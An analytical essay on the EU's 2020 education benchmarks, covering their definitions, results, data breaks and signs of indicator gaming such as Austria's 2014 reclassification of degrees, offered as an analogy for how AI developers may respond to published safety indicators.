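# Fixed-date numeric benchmarks with yearly monitoring: what the EU's 2020 education targets suggest about how AI developers will respond to safety indicators

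## How the seven 2020 education benchmarks worked

In May 2009, European Union governments agreed on five education benchmarks for 2020, and they added a sixth in 2011 and a seventh in 2012. A benchmark, in EU usage, is the value that governments wanted the EU average of an indicator to reach by the deadline. An indicator here is a number or grade that stands for something harder to observe. The indicators included the share of young people who leave school early and the share of adults who take courses. From 2012, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published a yearly report on how far the EU average had moved.

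Outside groups now publish indicators that grade AI companies on safety and openness, and the companies have set dates for some of their own promises. The education benchmarks are a useful precedent because they ran from adoption to deadline in public. The comparison is only an analogy, since a government runs schools for a whole population and answers to voters, while a company sells a product and answers to its owners.

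### What the governments agreed

The founding text is the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions of 12 May 2009 on a strategic framework* (2009). The Council is the body in which ministers of the member states meet, and the framework goes by the short name ET 2020. The ministers set four broad objectives, on lifelong learning, quality, equity and creativity, and tied to them a set of "reference levels of European average performance", the formal name for the benchmarks. The five read as follows:

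- on average, "at least 15 % of adults should participate in lifelong learning";
- the share of low achievers among 15-year-olds, in reading, mathematics and science separately, "should be less than 15 %";
- the share of people aged 30 to 34 with "tertiary educational attainment", meaning a degree or similar qualification, "should be at least 40 %";
- the share of "early leavers from education and training", aged 18 to 24, "should be less than 10 %";
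- "at least 95 % of children" between four and the start of compulsory primary school "should participate in early childhood education".

Just above this list, the ministers stated that the benchmarks were not "concrete targets for individual countries to reach by 2020". Each government would consider how much it could contribute to the common average, given its own priorities and the state of the economy, so a country could contribute nothing without breaking any rule. From the start, the ministers also kept the right to adjust the benchmarks if major new developments called for it.

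The same text asked the Commission to propose further benchmarks, including one on study abroad and one on employment. Ministers agreed on the study-abroad benchmark at their meeting of 28–29 November 2011, as ACA (2011), a Brussels association for international higher education, reported. The European Commission's *Progress report on a Learning Mobility Benchmark* (2017) reproduces its two targets. The first was that at least 20% of higher education graduates should have studied or trained abroad, for three months or for 15 credits (a quarter of a normal study year). The second was that at least 6% of 18- to 34-year-olds with an initial vocational qualification should have trained abroad for two weeks or more, though shorter stays counted if an official Europass document recorded them.

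The employment benchmark followed in May 2012. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council conclusions on the employability of graduates from education and training* (2012), the version sent to ministers for adoption, sets a goal that 82% of recent graduates should have a job, compared with 76.5% in 2010. "Graduate" includes anyone who finished upper secondary school. The draft repeats the disclaimer about individual countries almost word for word.

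That makes seven, and the Commission's first yearly report lists seven. The official page for the *Education and Training Monitor* from Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training, lists six, as do several of the Commission's summaries. They all leave out study abroad, probably because nobody could calculate it properly. When ministers adopted the benchmark, no comparable European data existed for either higher education or vocational training. The Commission's first estimate for higher education was low, at 2.9% for 2013, because it covered only people who took a whole degree abroad, and only in some destination countries. For vocational training, 16 countries tried a household survey in 2014, but Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, judged the results for three of them too unreliable to publish.

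### Coordination without compulsion

National governments are responsible for education under EU law, so the ministers relied on the "open method of coordination". Under this method, governments agree on shared goals, measure themselves with common indicators, compare results and learn from one another's policies. The goals are not legally binding, and no government is fined for missing them. According to the 2009 text, success "depends on the political commitment of Member States". The text divides the decade into work cycles, the first lasting three years, and each cycle ends with a joint report by the Council and the Commission. The report could analyse a particular country's situation only with that country's full agreement.

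The yearly report was added later. The European Commission's *Draft 2012 Joint Report of the Council and the Commission* (2011) announced that an Education and Training Monitor would replace the existing progress report and appear every autumn. The first came out in November 2012. The Monitor compares all member states on each benchmark. The Commission intended it to inform the European Semester, the yearly process in which EU institutions review national economic policies and address recommendations to each government. The Semester carried more political weight than the benchmarks, which were formally voluntary.

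Two of the benchmarks, early leaving and degree attainment, carried extra weight because together they formed one of the five headline targets of Europe 2020, the EU's growth strategy for the decade. Most governments did set national targets for these two. In the Commission's 2011 list, the targets for early leaving range from about 5% in Poland and Slovenia to 29% in Malta, and those for degrees from about 26% in Italy and Romania to 60% in Ireland. Germany and Austria counted some qualifications below degree level towards their degree targets. A country could reach its national target and still have a high rate of early leaving. Malta's rate in 2019 was 16.7%, far below its 2011 target but still the second highest in the EU.

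National results were more uneven than the EU averages suggest. Cedefop's *How many young people leave education and training too early* reports that 15 countries had met their own early-leaving target by 2020. Its *How many young people have tertiary level qualification* reports that 12 had met their target for degrees.

### The results, and which EU they describe

The United Kingdom left the EU in January 2020, months before the final figures came out. The European Commission's *Education and Training Monitor 2020* (2020) therefore gives averages for the remaining 27 members (EU-27) and, in one short section, for the 28 including the UK (EU-28). Starting and last values in the table below are for the EU-27 unless marked otherwise. Most starting values come from the infographics the Commission issued with the 2020 edition; those for basic skills come from the European Union's *Education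 and Training Monitor 2021* (2021).

| Benchmark for 2020 | What the indicator counts | Data source | Start | Last value before the deadline | Same value for EU-28 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early leavers: below 10% | 18–24-year-olds with at most lower secondary schooling and no current education or training | EU Labour Force Survey | 14.0% (2009) | 10.2% (2019) | 10.3% | Just short in 2019; reached in 2020 (9.9%) |
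| Degrees: at least 40% | 30–34-year-olds with a tertiary qualification | EU Labour Force Survey | 31.1% (2009) | 40.3% (2019) | 41.6% | Reached |
| Preschool: at least 95% | Children from age four to compulsory primary school who attend early education | Joint UNESCO, OECD and Eurostat collection | 90.3% (2009) | 94.8% (2018) | 95.3% | Short by 0.2 points; reached with the UK |
| Basic skills: low achievers below 15% | 15-year-olds who score below a basic level, by subject | PISA, the OECD's international school test | Reading 19.7%, mathematics 22.7%, science 17.8% (2009) | Reading 22.5%, mathematics 22.9%, science 22.3% (2018) | 21.7%, 22.4%, 21.6% | Missed; all three further away than at the start |
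| Graduate employment: at least 82% | 20–34-year-olds in work one to three years after finishing upper secondary or higher education | EU Labour Force Survey | 78.0% (2009) | 80.9% (2019) | 81.5% | Missed by 1.1 points |
| Adult learning: at least 15% | 25–64-year-olds who took part in education or training in the past four weeks | EU Labour Force Survey | 7.9% (2009) | 10.8% (2019) | 11.3% | Missed by 4.2 points |
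| Study abroad: at least 20% (higher education) and 6% (vocational) | Graduates with a qualifying stay in another country | Administrative records; pilot household survey | No usable figure | 13.5% (2018); vocational 3.1% in a 16-country pilot (2014) | – | Below both levels, on incomplete data |

Preschool attendance is the only benchmark for which counting Britain changes whether the EU met the target. Britain's departure lowered the average from just above the target to just below it, though attendance itself had not changed. Eurostat announced in April 2019 that the EU had reached its target for degrees, with 40.7% in 2018 (Research Professional News, *Tertiary education target reached*, 2019). A year later, in *Europe 2020 education indicators in 2019* (2020), Eurostat again announced that the target had been reached, this time for the 27 remaining members.

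The executive summary of the 2020 Monitor gives EU-27 figures for most benchmarks, but for basic skills it gives the slightly better EU-28 figures without labelling them. In documents from before Croatia joined the EU in 2013, such as the European Commission's *Education and Training Monitor 2012* (2012), "EU-27" refers to a different set of countries, which includes the UK but not Croatia.

The results depend partly on whether "by 2020" includes 2020 itself. If it does, the benchmark for early leavers was reached, because the rate in the 2020 survey was 9.9%. Adult learning looks worse under the same rule, because participation dropped to 9.1% during the pandemic.

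### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and four responses

The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related point about social statistics, now called Campbell's law. He argued that the more heavily decisions rest on a number, the more reason people have to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to track. If schools drill pupils for a test, both laws imply that the scores may no longer reflect what the pupils know, but Campbell's also implies that the lessons may have got worse.

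An indicator can be treated as the sum of what it is meant to measure and everything else that affects the number. While nobody cares much about the number, the other influences tend to stay fairly steady, so changes in the indicator follow changes in what it is meant to measure. Pressure to improve the number gives people a reason to work on whichever part is easier to change.

People under that pressure can respond in four ways. In a hypothetical region of 1,000 adults, 100 took some training in the past four weeks, so the indicator is 10%. The region has promised to reach 15%.

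It can improve the thing measured. The region pays for evening courses, 50 more adults enrol, and the indicator reaches 15%.

Changing the survey's reference period can raise the indicator without any extra training. If the survey covers the past twelve months instead of the past four weeks, it counts everyone who took a course during the year. In this example that is 240 of 1,000 people, so the indicator jumps to 24%.

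A region can change its indicator by changing what it discloses or who takes part. Suppose it has five districts of 200 adults each, with 50, 40, 5, 3 and 2 people in training. If the two weakest districts stop reporting, the remaining three have 95 trainees among 600 adults, and the indicator rises from 10% to 15.8%.

The region can instead change the target, either by lowering it to 10%, which it has already met, or by extending the deadline for reaching 15% by ten years.

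Only the first response trains anybody, but the other three should not be assumed to be gaming, which means deliberately raising an indicator without improving what it stands for. A question about the past twelve months may give a truer picture of adult learning than one about the past four weeks, and a target can turn out to have been a bad idea. Statisticians use the term "break in series" for a change of definition or method that makes later figures incomparable with earlier ones, and a break alone is not evidence of motive. The UK's departure changed the membership behind every EU average, but nobody arranged it to influence the preschool figure.

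Gaming can also look like real improvement. In the invented region, 50 adults who attend a one-hour talk in the right month raise the indicator as much as 50 who complete a serious course. The early-leaving indicator can be gamed in a similar way. The European Commission acknowledged in 2020 that a young person without an upper secondary qualification no longer counts as an early leaver after joining even an informal course, which "may distort the picture". A government could in principle lower its rate by signing dropouts up for short courses, though the Commission did not accuse any government of doing so.

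### The case for publishing indicators, and the case against

The most obvious benefit is comparison between countries. In the 2012 Monitor, adult participation in learning ranged from 1.2% in the lowest country to 32.3% in the highest. A minister who sees only national statistics cannot know that such a gap exists, or that a neighbour has closed it. Publication also draws attention. When the 2020 edition appeared, the European teachers' unions put the failure into a headline, in ETUCE's *Education and Training Monitor Report 2020*. Such attention gives people who already want a reform evidence to cite. The Cedefop page presents the Monitor partly as material for national reform debates, but that does not show how often ministers used it that way.

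A benchmark can also prompt the collection of new data. In 2011 the European Commission found that only six member states systematically collected and analysed data on early leaving. The benchmark for study abroad was set before the statistics were in place. A 2013 EU regulation then required member states to report on their mobile students, and the Commission later credited that legal basis with regular, good-quality reporting. The law did more to fill the gap than the benchmark alone, since the vocational half of the benchmark had no such requirement and still lacked a workable data source in 2017.

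The first objection to publishing such numbers is the distortion that Goodhart and Campbell described. The second is that people may neglect whatever the numbers leave out. The preschool benchmark counts the children who attend but doesn't measure what happens once they are there. The Commission wrote in its first Monitor that provision "must be of sufficient quality", and eight years later it was still naming countries where quality was uneven. The employment benchmark counts any job as a success. The Council of the European Union anticipated that problem and asked for separate analysis of whether graduates' jobs matched their education, but the 82% target doesn't take this into account.

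Averages also obscure differences between groups. In 2019, early leavers made up 8.9% of native-born young people in the EU-27 and 22.2% of those born abroad. A government that wanted the quickest fall in the average might well concentrate on pupils who were close to finishing school rather than those who were hardest to help.

How much these objections matter depends on the consequences attached to the number. A collective EU average that binds no particular country gives a ministry little reason to cheat and just as little reason to act, since other countries can improve the average. One would therefore expect more gaming and more effort on the two headline benchmarks, which had national targets, than on the other five.

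### Why a trend after publication does not prove an effect

The table shows what happened but not what would have happened without the benchmarks, so it does not measure their effect.

The degree benchmark was the only clear success, which makes it the clearest warning against crediting the benchmarks with the progress that followed. In Eurostat's series, the share of people with degrees rose from 22.5% in 2002, the first year, to 31.1% in 2009, or about 1.2 percentage points a year. Over the next ten years, with the benchmark in place and the Commission reporting on it, the rise averaged about 0.9 points a year. Had the earlier pace continued, the share in 2019 would have been about 43%, not 40.3%. The rise to 40% is therefore no evidence that the benchmark worked, though the slowdown doesn't show that the benchmark held growth back, since growth may get harder as the share climbs and definitions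 changed along the way.

Early leaving followed much the same pattern. Love Cyprus' *The EU reached its tertiary education attainment target with 40.3% in 2019*, a report on the same Eurostat release, gives the 2002 rate as 16.9%. The rate then fell by roughly 0.4 percentage points a year both before and after 2009. Member states had already agreed to the same 10% level in 2003, so the period before 2009 is not a clean baseline.

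Official forecasts are an unreliable substitute for the missing comparison. The European Commission warned in 2011 that on current trends Europe would not get early school leaving below 10%. But extending the 2002–2009 trend, using today's EU-27 figures, gives about 9.5% in 2020 with no extra effort. The warning is therefore weak evidence that the pressure that followed caused the later success.

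Outside events can affect an indicator more than everything else combined. The employment rate of recent graduates fell from 81% in 2008 to 76.5% in 2010, during the financial crisis, and was 81.5% in 2019 with the UK still included. That is a gain of 5 percentage points since 2010, but only about half a point since 2008. When the Council adopted the benchmark, it listed labour law, demography and the general state of the economy among the causes that education policy does not control. Participation in adult learning dropped from 10.8% to 9.1% in 2020 and returned to 10.8% in 2021. The European Commission thought the health measures against COVID-19 were the likely cause of the drop.

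There is also no proper control group. All member states took on the same benchmarks in the same years, and countries outside the EU differ in too many other ways to serve as one. The choice of goals also adds bias, since governments may prefer goals they expect to reach anyway.

The same reasoning applies to the missed benchmarks. Adult learning fell far short of its benchmark, but it might have done worse without monitoring. Better evidence of an effect would be, for example, policymakers citing the benchmark when they drafted a reform, or countries that the Commission had singled out changing course while similar countries it had left alone did not.

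## Early school leaving and preschool attendance

Early leaving and preschool attendance were the benchmarks that governments could pursue most directly, because they can keep teenagers in school longer and pay for nursery places but cannot legislate for 15-year-olds to read better. The EU average ended within 0.2 percentage points of both targets, narrowly meeting one and missing the other, so small doubts about the data matter a good deal.

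### Who counts as an early leaver

The early-leaving figure comes from the EU Labour Force Survey, in which interviewers ask a sample of residents about their work and education. Eurostat's *Early leavers from education and training* (2025) defines an early leaver as someone aged 18 to 24 who has at most lower secondary schooling and had no education or training, at a school or on an organised course elsewhere, in the four weeks before the interview. Eurostat divides the number of early leavers by the number of people that age who answered the questions about schooling and courses.

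The indicator changes slowly because it covers seven birth years at once. Someone who drops out at 16 enters the count at 18 and stays in it until 25, unless they return to education. A reform that kept every 16-year-old in school would take about eight years to show up fully in the indicator.

The EU's share of early school leavers was 13.8% in 2010, about 11% in 2015 and 9.9% in 2020. Nearly three-quarters of the fall came in the first half of the decade, when jobs for young people were scarce. Most of the fall also came from countries that started with high rates. European Data Journalism Network's *Early school leaving is a growing problem in some EU countries* (2026) reports that 19 of the 27 members were below 10% in 2014 and 20 in 2024. Slovakia's rate rose from 4.9% in 2009 to 8.3% in 2019, but it stayed below 10% throughout and the rise had no visible effect on the EU result.

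### Portugal and Spain

In 2009, about 31% of young people in both Portugal and Spain were counted as early leavers. By 2019, according to the European Commission, the rate had fallen by 20.3 points to 10.6% in Portugal and by 13.6 points to 17.3% in Spain. Spain has roughly a tenth of the EU's 18- to 24-year-olds and Portugal about a fortieth. By that rough weighting, the two countries accounted for nearly half of the EU's fall of 3.8 points.

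Portugal's national target for early school leaving was 10% and Spain's was 15%. Cedefop lists Portugal, but not Spain, among the countries that had met their target by 2020. Spain met its target later, and its rate was 12.8% in 2025, according to the Spanish government's *Early school leaving continues to fall, reaching an all-time low of 12.8%* (La Moncloa, 2026).

Portugal's best-known reform, a 2009 law that raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 18, doesn't fit the timing of the fall well. The law applied only to pupils who were then in seventh grade or below, and the oldest of them turned 18 in about 2015. By 2014 Portugal's rate had already dropped to 17.3%, two-thirds of the way to its 2019 level. An earlier expansion of vocational courses in secondary schools, partly funded by the European Social Fund, is more likely to explain that part of the fall.

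In Spain the regions run the schools, and national programmes work through agreements with them. PROA+, the programme that the Commission singled out in 2020, provides extra teaching and mentoring in schools where many pupils fail or repeat a year. The regions approved its outline only in May 2020, so it can't explain anything that happened before the deadline. Neither can Romania's early-warning system for pupils at risk, which was developed with EU support and began a two-year pilot in June 2020.

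### Did the recession keep teenagers in school?

The collapse of Spain's housing boom could also explain the fall in early school leaving, without any effect from education policy. During the boom, building firms hired large numbers of young men without qualifications. When it ended, those jobs disappeared, and a 16-year-old gave up much less by staying in school.

Diaz-Serrano and Nilsson (2020), in *The Regional Anatomy of School Dropouts in Spain*, give some idea of how strong the pull was. Construction employed more than 20% of male workers between 2000 and 2007, but only about 1.5% of female workers. They also cite a survey of 9,000 Spanish secondary pupils in which half of those in the last compulsory year said they would leave at once for a long-term job, though they might not have done so in practice.

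The two economists then tried to separate the causes. They tested whether early leaving in Spain's regions rose between 2002 and 2013 when a particular industry's share of regional jobs grew. Their model controls for fixed differences between regions, each region's long-run trend, and anything that affected all of Spain in the same year. A one-point rise in construction's share of men's jobs went with a rise of about 0.4 points in early leaving among boys. Construction had no clear effect on girls, but their early leaving also rose by about 0.4 points with each one-point rise in the share of jobs in shops, hotels and other low-skill services.

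These effects are large, but they seem to explain only part of the fall in early leaving. If construction's share of men's jobs fell from 20% to 10%, the estimate implies that boys' early leaving would fall by about four points. The actual fall between 2004 and 2016 was 16 points, from 39% to 23%, so the building slump might explain perhaps a quarter of it. The true share could well be higher, because the model leaves out effects common to all regions, such as those of a national recession.

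Diaz-Serrano and Nilsson also found no significant effect of public spending on education, and concluded that regional authorities seem unable to influence early leaving. Their estimate is too imprecise to support such a strong conclusion. For boys, the effect of spending an extra 1% of regional GDP on education could be anything from a two-point fall in early leaving to a rise of more than four points.

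The European Commission's own analysis of EU countries from 2006 to 2017 found no statistically significant link between unemployment among young people with little schooling and early leaving the following year, which is evidence against the recession as an explanation. The Spanish study suggests that one reason for this result is that the unemployment rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of jobs. Ireland's technology boom of the 1990s encouraged young people to study, while Spain's boom drew them out of school. An average across countries could easily hide both effects.

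The schooling of the parents' generation did matter in the Commission's analysis. When the share of women aged 45 to 54 with at most lower secondary education was one percentage point higher, early leaving was about 0.4 points higher. A third explanation for the falls in southern Europe is therefore that better-educated women were reaching that age, which should reduce early leaving even if schools did not change.

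The recession explains the fall in early leaving less well after 2015. If teenagers had stayed in school only because jobs were scarce, early leaving should have risen again once firms were hiring. Instead, Spain's rate fell from 20% in 2015 to 12.8% in 2025, and Portugal's reached 6.6% in 2024. The test is imperfect because Spanish construction never regained its boom-time share of jobs, but such a large and lasting fall is hard to attribute to the slump alone. Neither the slump nor the shared EU benchmark explains by itself why Portugal's rate fell so much further than Spain's from the same starting point.

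Better causal evidence that schools can reduce dropout comes from France. In a large randomised experiment that the European Commission describes, schools invited the parents of low-achieving pupils to a series of meetings near the end of lower secondary school, to help them choose a suitable next course. A year later, 5% of the pupils had dropped out, compared with 9% without the meetings. The experiment shows that a fairly cheap measure can reduce dropout, but not whether the benchmark led any government to adopt one.

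### How firm the 9.9% is

The EU met its benchmark by 0.1 points. According to the European Commission's *Early school leaving in the EU*, the 2024 rate of 9.4% represented about 3.1 million people, so 0.1 points is around 33,000 young people across 27 countries. A modest error in one large country's figures would reverse the result. In 2020, the largest country had serious problems with its survey.

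In 2020, Germany redesigned its household survey and moved it to a new IT system, which had technical problems. Then the pandemic made home interviews almost impossible, and the statistics agencies mostly stopped sending reminders. Non-response was about 35% that year, according to *Employment Methodological Changes and its impact in 2020* by Destatis, the German statistics office. It fell to about 14% the following year, according to Destatis' *Employment Methodological Changes and its impact in 2021*.

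Eurostat's *Publication note on German EU-LFS in 2020* (2020) calls the German sample biased. Eurostat used estimates from a larger German survey in the EU averages for its main indicators, but used the biased sample for more detailed tables. Both sets of EU figures for 2020 relied on weak German data.

*Early school-leavers, by migration background and sex* (2025), a table from Germany's research ministry, BMFTR, gives German rates of 10.2% for 2020 and 11.9% for 2021, with a warning not to compare 2020 with later years. Some of the increase may be real, since the rate went on rising to 13.3% in 2023. But Germany has nearly a fifth of the EU's young people, so if its true rate in 2020 was already 11.9%, the EU average was about 10.2% and the EU missed the benchmark.

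Italy's figures raise a similar doubt. Its rate for 2020 was first published as 13.1%, but Il Sole 24 Ore's *School drop out in the EU* now gives 14.2%, which suggests a later revision. Italy has about an eighth of the EU's young people, so that change alone could add more than 0.1 points to the EU average. This may be why the European Data Journalism Network puts the EU rate at 10% when the pandemic hit and dates the success to "between 2020 and 2021".

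Breaks in series also make the longer trend less exact. Cedefop lists eight countries, including Germany, whose 2020 figures can't be reliably compared with those from 2015. In its quality notes to *Early leavers from education and training by sex*, Eurostat rates comparability over time at only "3 to 4 data points", although the series covers more than ten years.

Even so, the decline was real. The EU rate was 9.7% in 2021, including the higher German figure, and 9.1% in 2025, as Trindade Pereira (2026) reported in *Education* for the broadcaster Euronews. Survey rules changed again in 2021, so that comparison also has a break in it. The average almost certainly fell below 10% around the deadline, but the data cannot show whether it did so in 2020 or a year late.

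### Whether easier qualifications helped

A country can also reduce its early leaving rate by making the upper secondary certificate easier to get, or by counting more courses as upper secondary. The definitions leave some room for the second. Up to 2013, Eurostat counted people as early leavers if their only upper secondary qualification came from certain short courses. From 2014 it used a new international classification without that category. The European Data Journalism Network notes that countries still have some discretion in classifying programmes that cover only part of a level. This discretion doesn't show that any country reclassified courses to lower its rate.

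The pandemic may have made certificates easier to obtain for a while. France and Sweden cancelled final exams in 2020 and relied on teachers' assessments instead. The change affected only one of the seven birth years in the indicator, and pupils who fail often repeat the year and so don't count as leavers. The effect was probably tiny, but it could have mattered because the margin was also tiny.

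The European Commission reports that the share of 20- to 24-year-olds who had completed upper secondary school rose by 4.8 percentage points between 2009 and 2019, to 83.5%. This is reassuring, because if governments had mainly been enrolling dropouts in short courses, early leaving would have fallen without a rise in completion.

Completion rates don't measure whether the certificates kept their value, however. Italian researchers use the term "implicit dropout" for pupils who finish school without the skills that their certificate implies. Among pupils in the final year of Italian upper secondary school, the share with completely inadequate skills was 7.5% in 2019, almost 10% in 2021 and 2022, and 8.7% in 2025. Italy's early-leaving rate fell sharply over the same years. A falling early-leaving rate is therefore poor evidence of what pupils have learned. The two trends don't prove that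 standards fell, because school closures are an obvious reason for the weaker skills.

### Preschool attendance from age four

Preschool attendance rose by about half a percentage point a year from 2009 and reached 94.8% in 2018. A few countries with low attendance kept it below the 95% benchmark. The European Commission names Greece at 75.2%, Croatia at 81.0%, Slovakia at 82.2%, Bulgaria at 82.4% and Romania at 86.3%. Children from poor, migrant and Roma families were less likely to attend, and places were unevenly spread within Spain, Portugal, Croatia and Italy.

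The most direct way to raise preschool attendance is to make it compulsory. In 2020 Bulgaria was lowering its compulsory preschool age to four, and Belgium and Slovakia were lowering theirs to five. These laws came too late to affect the 2018 figure. Bulgaria's covers the whole age group that the benchmark counts, while Slovakia's leaves out four-year-olds. Belgium's could add very little because almost every five-year-old there already attended. Germany and Italy instead gave families targeted financial support.

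The choice of starting age matters as much as some of these policies. When the EU began to count from age three for its next set of targets, the average for 2019 was 92.8%, according to the European Union. The new starting age changed the measured rate without changing how many children attended preschool. The Monitor also switched to the new measure before data were available for 2020, the old benchmark's deadline year.

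A legal duty can raise preschool attendance without improving quality. In 2020 the Commission named five countries for uneven quality: Austria, Sweden, Denmark, Malta and Romania. Sweden and Denmark both have long-established public childcare. Austria and Malta were reviewing the qualifications they required of staff, and Lithuania was building a system to assess quality.

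## Degrees and adult learning: how definitions moved the figures

The EU passed its benchmark for degrees by 0.3 percentage points and missed the one for adult learning by 4.2. Both averages rose over the decade, and part of each increase came from a change in how one country's figures were counted. Austria's share of people with degrees rose by almost 13 points in 2014, the year Eurostat switched to a new classification of courses. France's rate of adult learning roughly tripled after its statistical office rewrote a questionnaire in 2013.

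### What counts as tertiary education

The benchmark for degrees counts all tertiary education, which includes more than university. To compare school systems, statisticians sort courses into the levels of UNESCO's International Standard Classification of Education (ISCED). In the 1997 version, levels 5 and 6 were tertiary. Level 5 was split into academic courses (5A) and vocational courses of about two years (5B). Level 4 covered courses that went beyond upper secondary school but did not count as tertiary.

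UNESCO revised the scheme in 2011 and split tertiary education into four levels: short courses (level 5), bachelor's degrees (6), master's degrees (7) and doctorates (8). According to Eurostat, Austria is the only member state where the switch to the revised scheme in 2014 caused a break in series for this indicator.

### Austria's jump in 2014

The Austrian exception is mostly due to one type of school, the higher vocational colleges (BHS), which take pupils from 14 to 19. Cedefop describes their final certificate as a double qualification because it prepares graduates for senior positions in business and gives them general access to higher education. More than half go on to further study.

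The old classification put these colleges at level 4, so a graduate who went straight to work was counted as having no tertiary education. The new one counts the last two years of the college as a short tertiary course. A 32-year-old with a certificate from 2001 therefore had no tertiary qualification in the 2013 figures but would have had one in the 2014 figures. The change did not affect graduates who had gone on to finish a university degree, because they were already counted.

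The figures below come from four of Eurostat's yearly releases: *Europe 2020 headline indicators on education* (2013), *Europe 2020 education indicators in the EU28 in 2013* (2014), *Europe 2020 education indicators in 2014* (2015) and the April 2020 release.

| Share of 30–34-year-olds with tertiary education | Austria | Slovakia | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 20.5% | 14.3% | 26.1% |
| 2010 | 23.5% | 22.1% | 29.8% |
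| 2012 | 26.3% | 23.7% | 31.9% |
| 2013 | 27.3% | 26.9% | 32.9% |
| 2014 | 40.0% (break in series) | 26.9% | 31.4% |
| 2019 | 42.4% | 40.1% | 35.5% |

The European Commission's 2020 Monitor gives Austria's figure as 23.4% in 2009 and 42.4% in 2019. Two-thirds of that 19-point rise, 12.7 points, came in 2014. The figure rose 3.9 points between 2009 and 2013, and 2.4 points in the five years after 2014.

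Some of the 12.7-point rise would have happened without the reclassification, because the share had been growing by about a point a year. The reclassification therefore accounts for roughly 12 points of the rise over the decade, and everything else for about 7. The EU average rose by 9.2 points over the same period, so on this estimate Austria improved more slowly than average, although its published figures make it look like one of the fastest improvers.

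DBnomics' *Tertiary educational attainment by sex, age group 30-34*, a copy of Eurostat's data, shows the same pattern in the full yearly series for women. The share rose slowly from 23.9% in 2009 to 27.8% in 2013, jumped to 41.6% in 2014, fell to 40.0% in 2015 and reached 45.6% in 2019. The 2015 dip suggests that the survey can be off by a point or two in any one year, so the 12-point estimate isn't exact.

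Figures for a slightly different age group allow a rough check. Germany's vocational training institute, BIBB, reports that 42% of Austrians aged 25 to 34 had tertiary education in 2019, including 15% of the whole age group whose highest qualification was a short course. Without the short courses, Austria's figure would be about 27%, close to its level before the switch. The 15 points are somewhat more than the estimated 12, probably because the old scheme already counted some short courses as tertiary.

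The reclassification also distorted a comparison within Austria by making immigrants appear to have fallen behind people born there. According to the Commission, 24.1% of people born abroad had tertiary education in 2009, against 23.2% of people born in Austria. In 2019, people born abroad were 3.5 points behind, probably because few of them had gone to an Austrian vocational college and the new rule therefore raised their figure less.

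Eurostat flagged the break in its 2015 release and stopped showing the earlier Austrian figures in the same table. In 2020 the Commission printed the old and new figures side by side without a flag, although it flagged a break for adult learning a few lines below. But Eurostat's 2015 release also listed Austria among the countries that had met their national target, although the method had just changed.

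Within a few years, official assessments no longer showed degree attainment as a weakness for Austria. Cedefop's *On the way to 2020* (2015) listed it as the only indicator on which Austria compared less favourably with the EU, at 27.3% against 36.8%. Two years later, Cedefop put Austria slightly above the EU average, with 40.1% against 39.1% in 2016. By 2019, the Austrian Parliament's *Nationales Reformprogramm*, the government's yearly reform plan, reported that the country had reached both of its education targets.

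The Austrian reclassification also affected the EU average. Austria has about a fiftieth of the EU's people in their early thirties, so 12 extra points there add roughly a quarter of a point to the average. When Eurostat announced in April 2020 that the EU had reached its target, the 2019 figure was only 0.3 points above it. Without the reclassification, that result would have been too close to call. The final result doesn't depend on it, because Cedefop gives an EU average of 41% for 2020.

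### Germany's broader target

Germany also counted level 4 qualifications, which there include many vocational courses, towards its national target of 42%. Austria's target of 38% also included the level 4 courses that lead on to higher education. The wording of the common goal, which Cedefop quotes as "tertiary education qualifications (or equivalent)", gave both countries some room for this.

The mismatch made both countries look further from their targets than they were. In 2013 Eurostat left their targets blank because the definitions did not fully match. A year later it printed the targets next to the narrower EU figures, with a footnote, so Austria appeared to have 27.3% against a target of 38%. The reclassification brought the Austrian indicator roughly into line with the definition the government had already been using for its target.

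Nothing similar happened for Germany. In 2019 its figure was 35.5% on the EU definition, while its target of 42% used the national definition. Eurostat did not list it among the 18 countries that had met their targets. Level 4 qualifications added about 15 points to the German figure in 2024. If they added a similar amount in 2019, Germany had comfortably passed its target.

BIBB found almost no short tertiary courses in Germany, where 33% of people aged 25 to 34 had tertiary education in 2019. Austria is nine points ahead of Germany if short courses count, and about six points behind if they don't. The two countries' ranking on this indicator therefore depends mostly on how the classification treats their vocational diplomas.

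In Germany, the share fell by 1.5 points between 2013 and 2014. It barely changed among men, but among women it dropped from 33.7% to 30.8%. About a fifth of the age group turns over each year, so a real fall of that size would require women turning 30 to be some 15 points less likely to have a degree than those turning 35, which is hard to believe. The new classification, or some other change in the survey, probably removed a set of qualifications that mainly women hold, even though Eurostat treats the German series as comparable.

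### Slovakia without a break

Slovakia and Austria were both at about 27% in 2013 and above 40% in 2019. Slovakia's share did not change in 2014, the year of the new classification, and Eurostat reports no break in its series. The whole 13-point rise came in the next five years. The share rose from 31.5% to 48.3% among Slovak women and from 22.5% to 32.2% among Slovak men.

A rise that fast is possible because the indicator covers only five birth years. Everyone who was 30 to 34 in 2014 had left the age group by 2019, so the two figures describe different people, born in the early and the late 1980s. The younger group seems to have had more graduates, and there is no sign that a definition caused the rise. Emigration may have changed the mix of people left to survey, though, and the indicator doesn't measure what the degrees were worth.

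However, this doesn't make Slovakia a success for the benchmark. People aged 30 to 34 in 2019 were 20 to 24 when ministers adopted the target, and most of those who would ever go to university had probably started by then. If a government had responded by opening university places for 19-year-olds in 2010, the first of them would not have entered the 30 to 34 age group until 2021. The same delay applies in every member state. Apart from persuading adults to return to study, reclassification was one of the few ways to change this indicator quickly.

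### Did Austria reclassify to reach the target?

One study provides some evidence of motive. *Internationale Einstufung der österreichischen Berufsbildung* (Schneeberger, 2010) was commissioned by the education ministry's vocational section and published by the Austrian business-funded institute ibw in May 2010, a year after ministers adopted the benchmarks. It opens with the 40% benchmark. Schneeberger wrote that Austria could reach it only by examining how it had assigned its courses to levels 4 and 5B and changing the assignments where necessary, because more university students alone would not be enough.

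So at least one ministry had paid for advice that tied reclassification to the target, and four years later a reclassification raised Austria's figure from 27% to 40%. Taken alone, this looks a lot like gaming.

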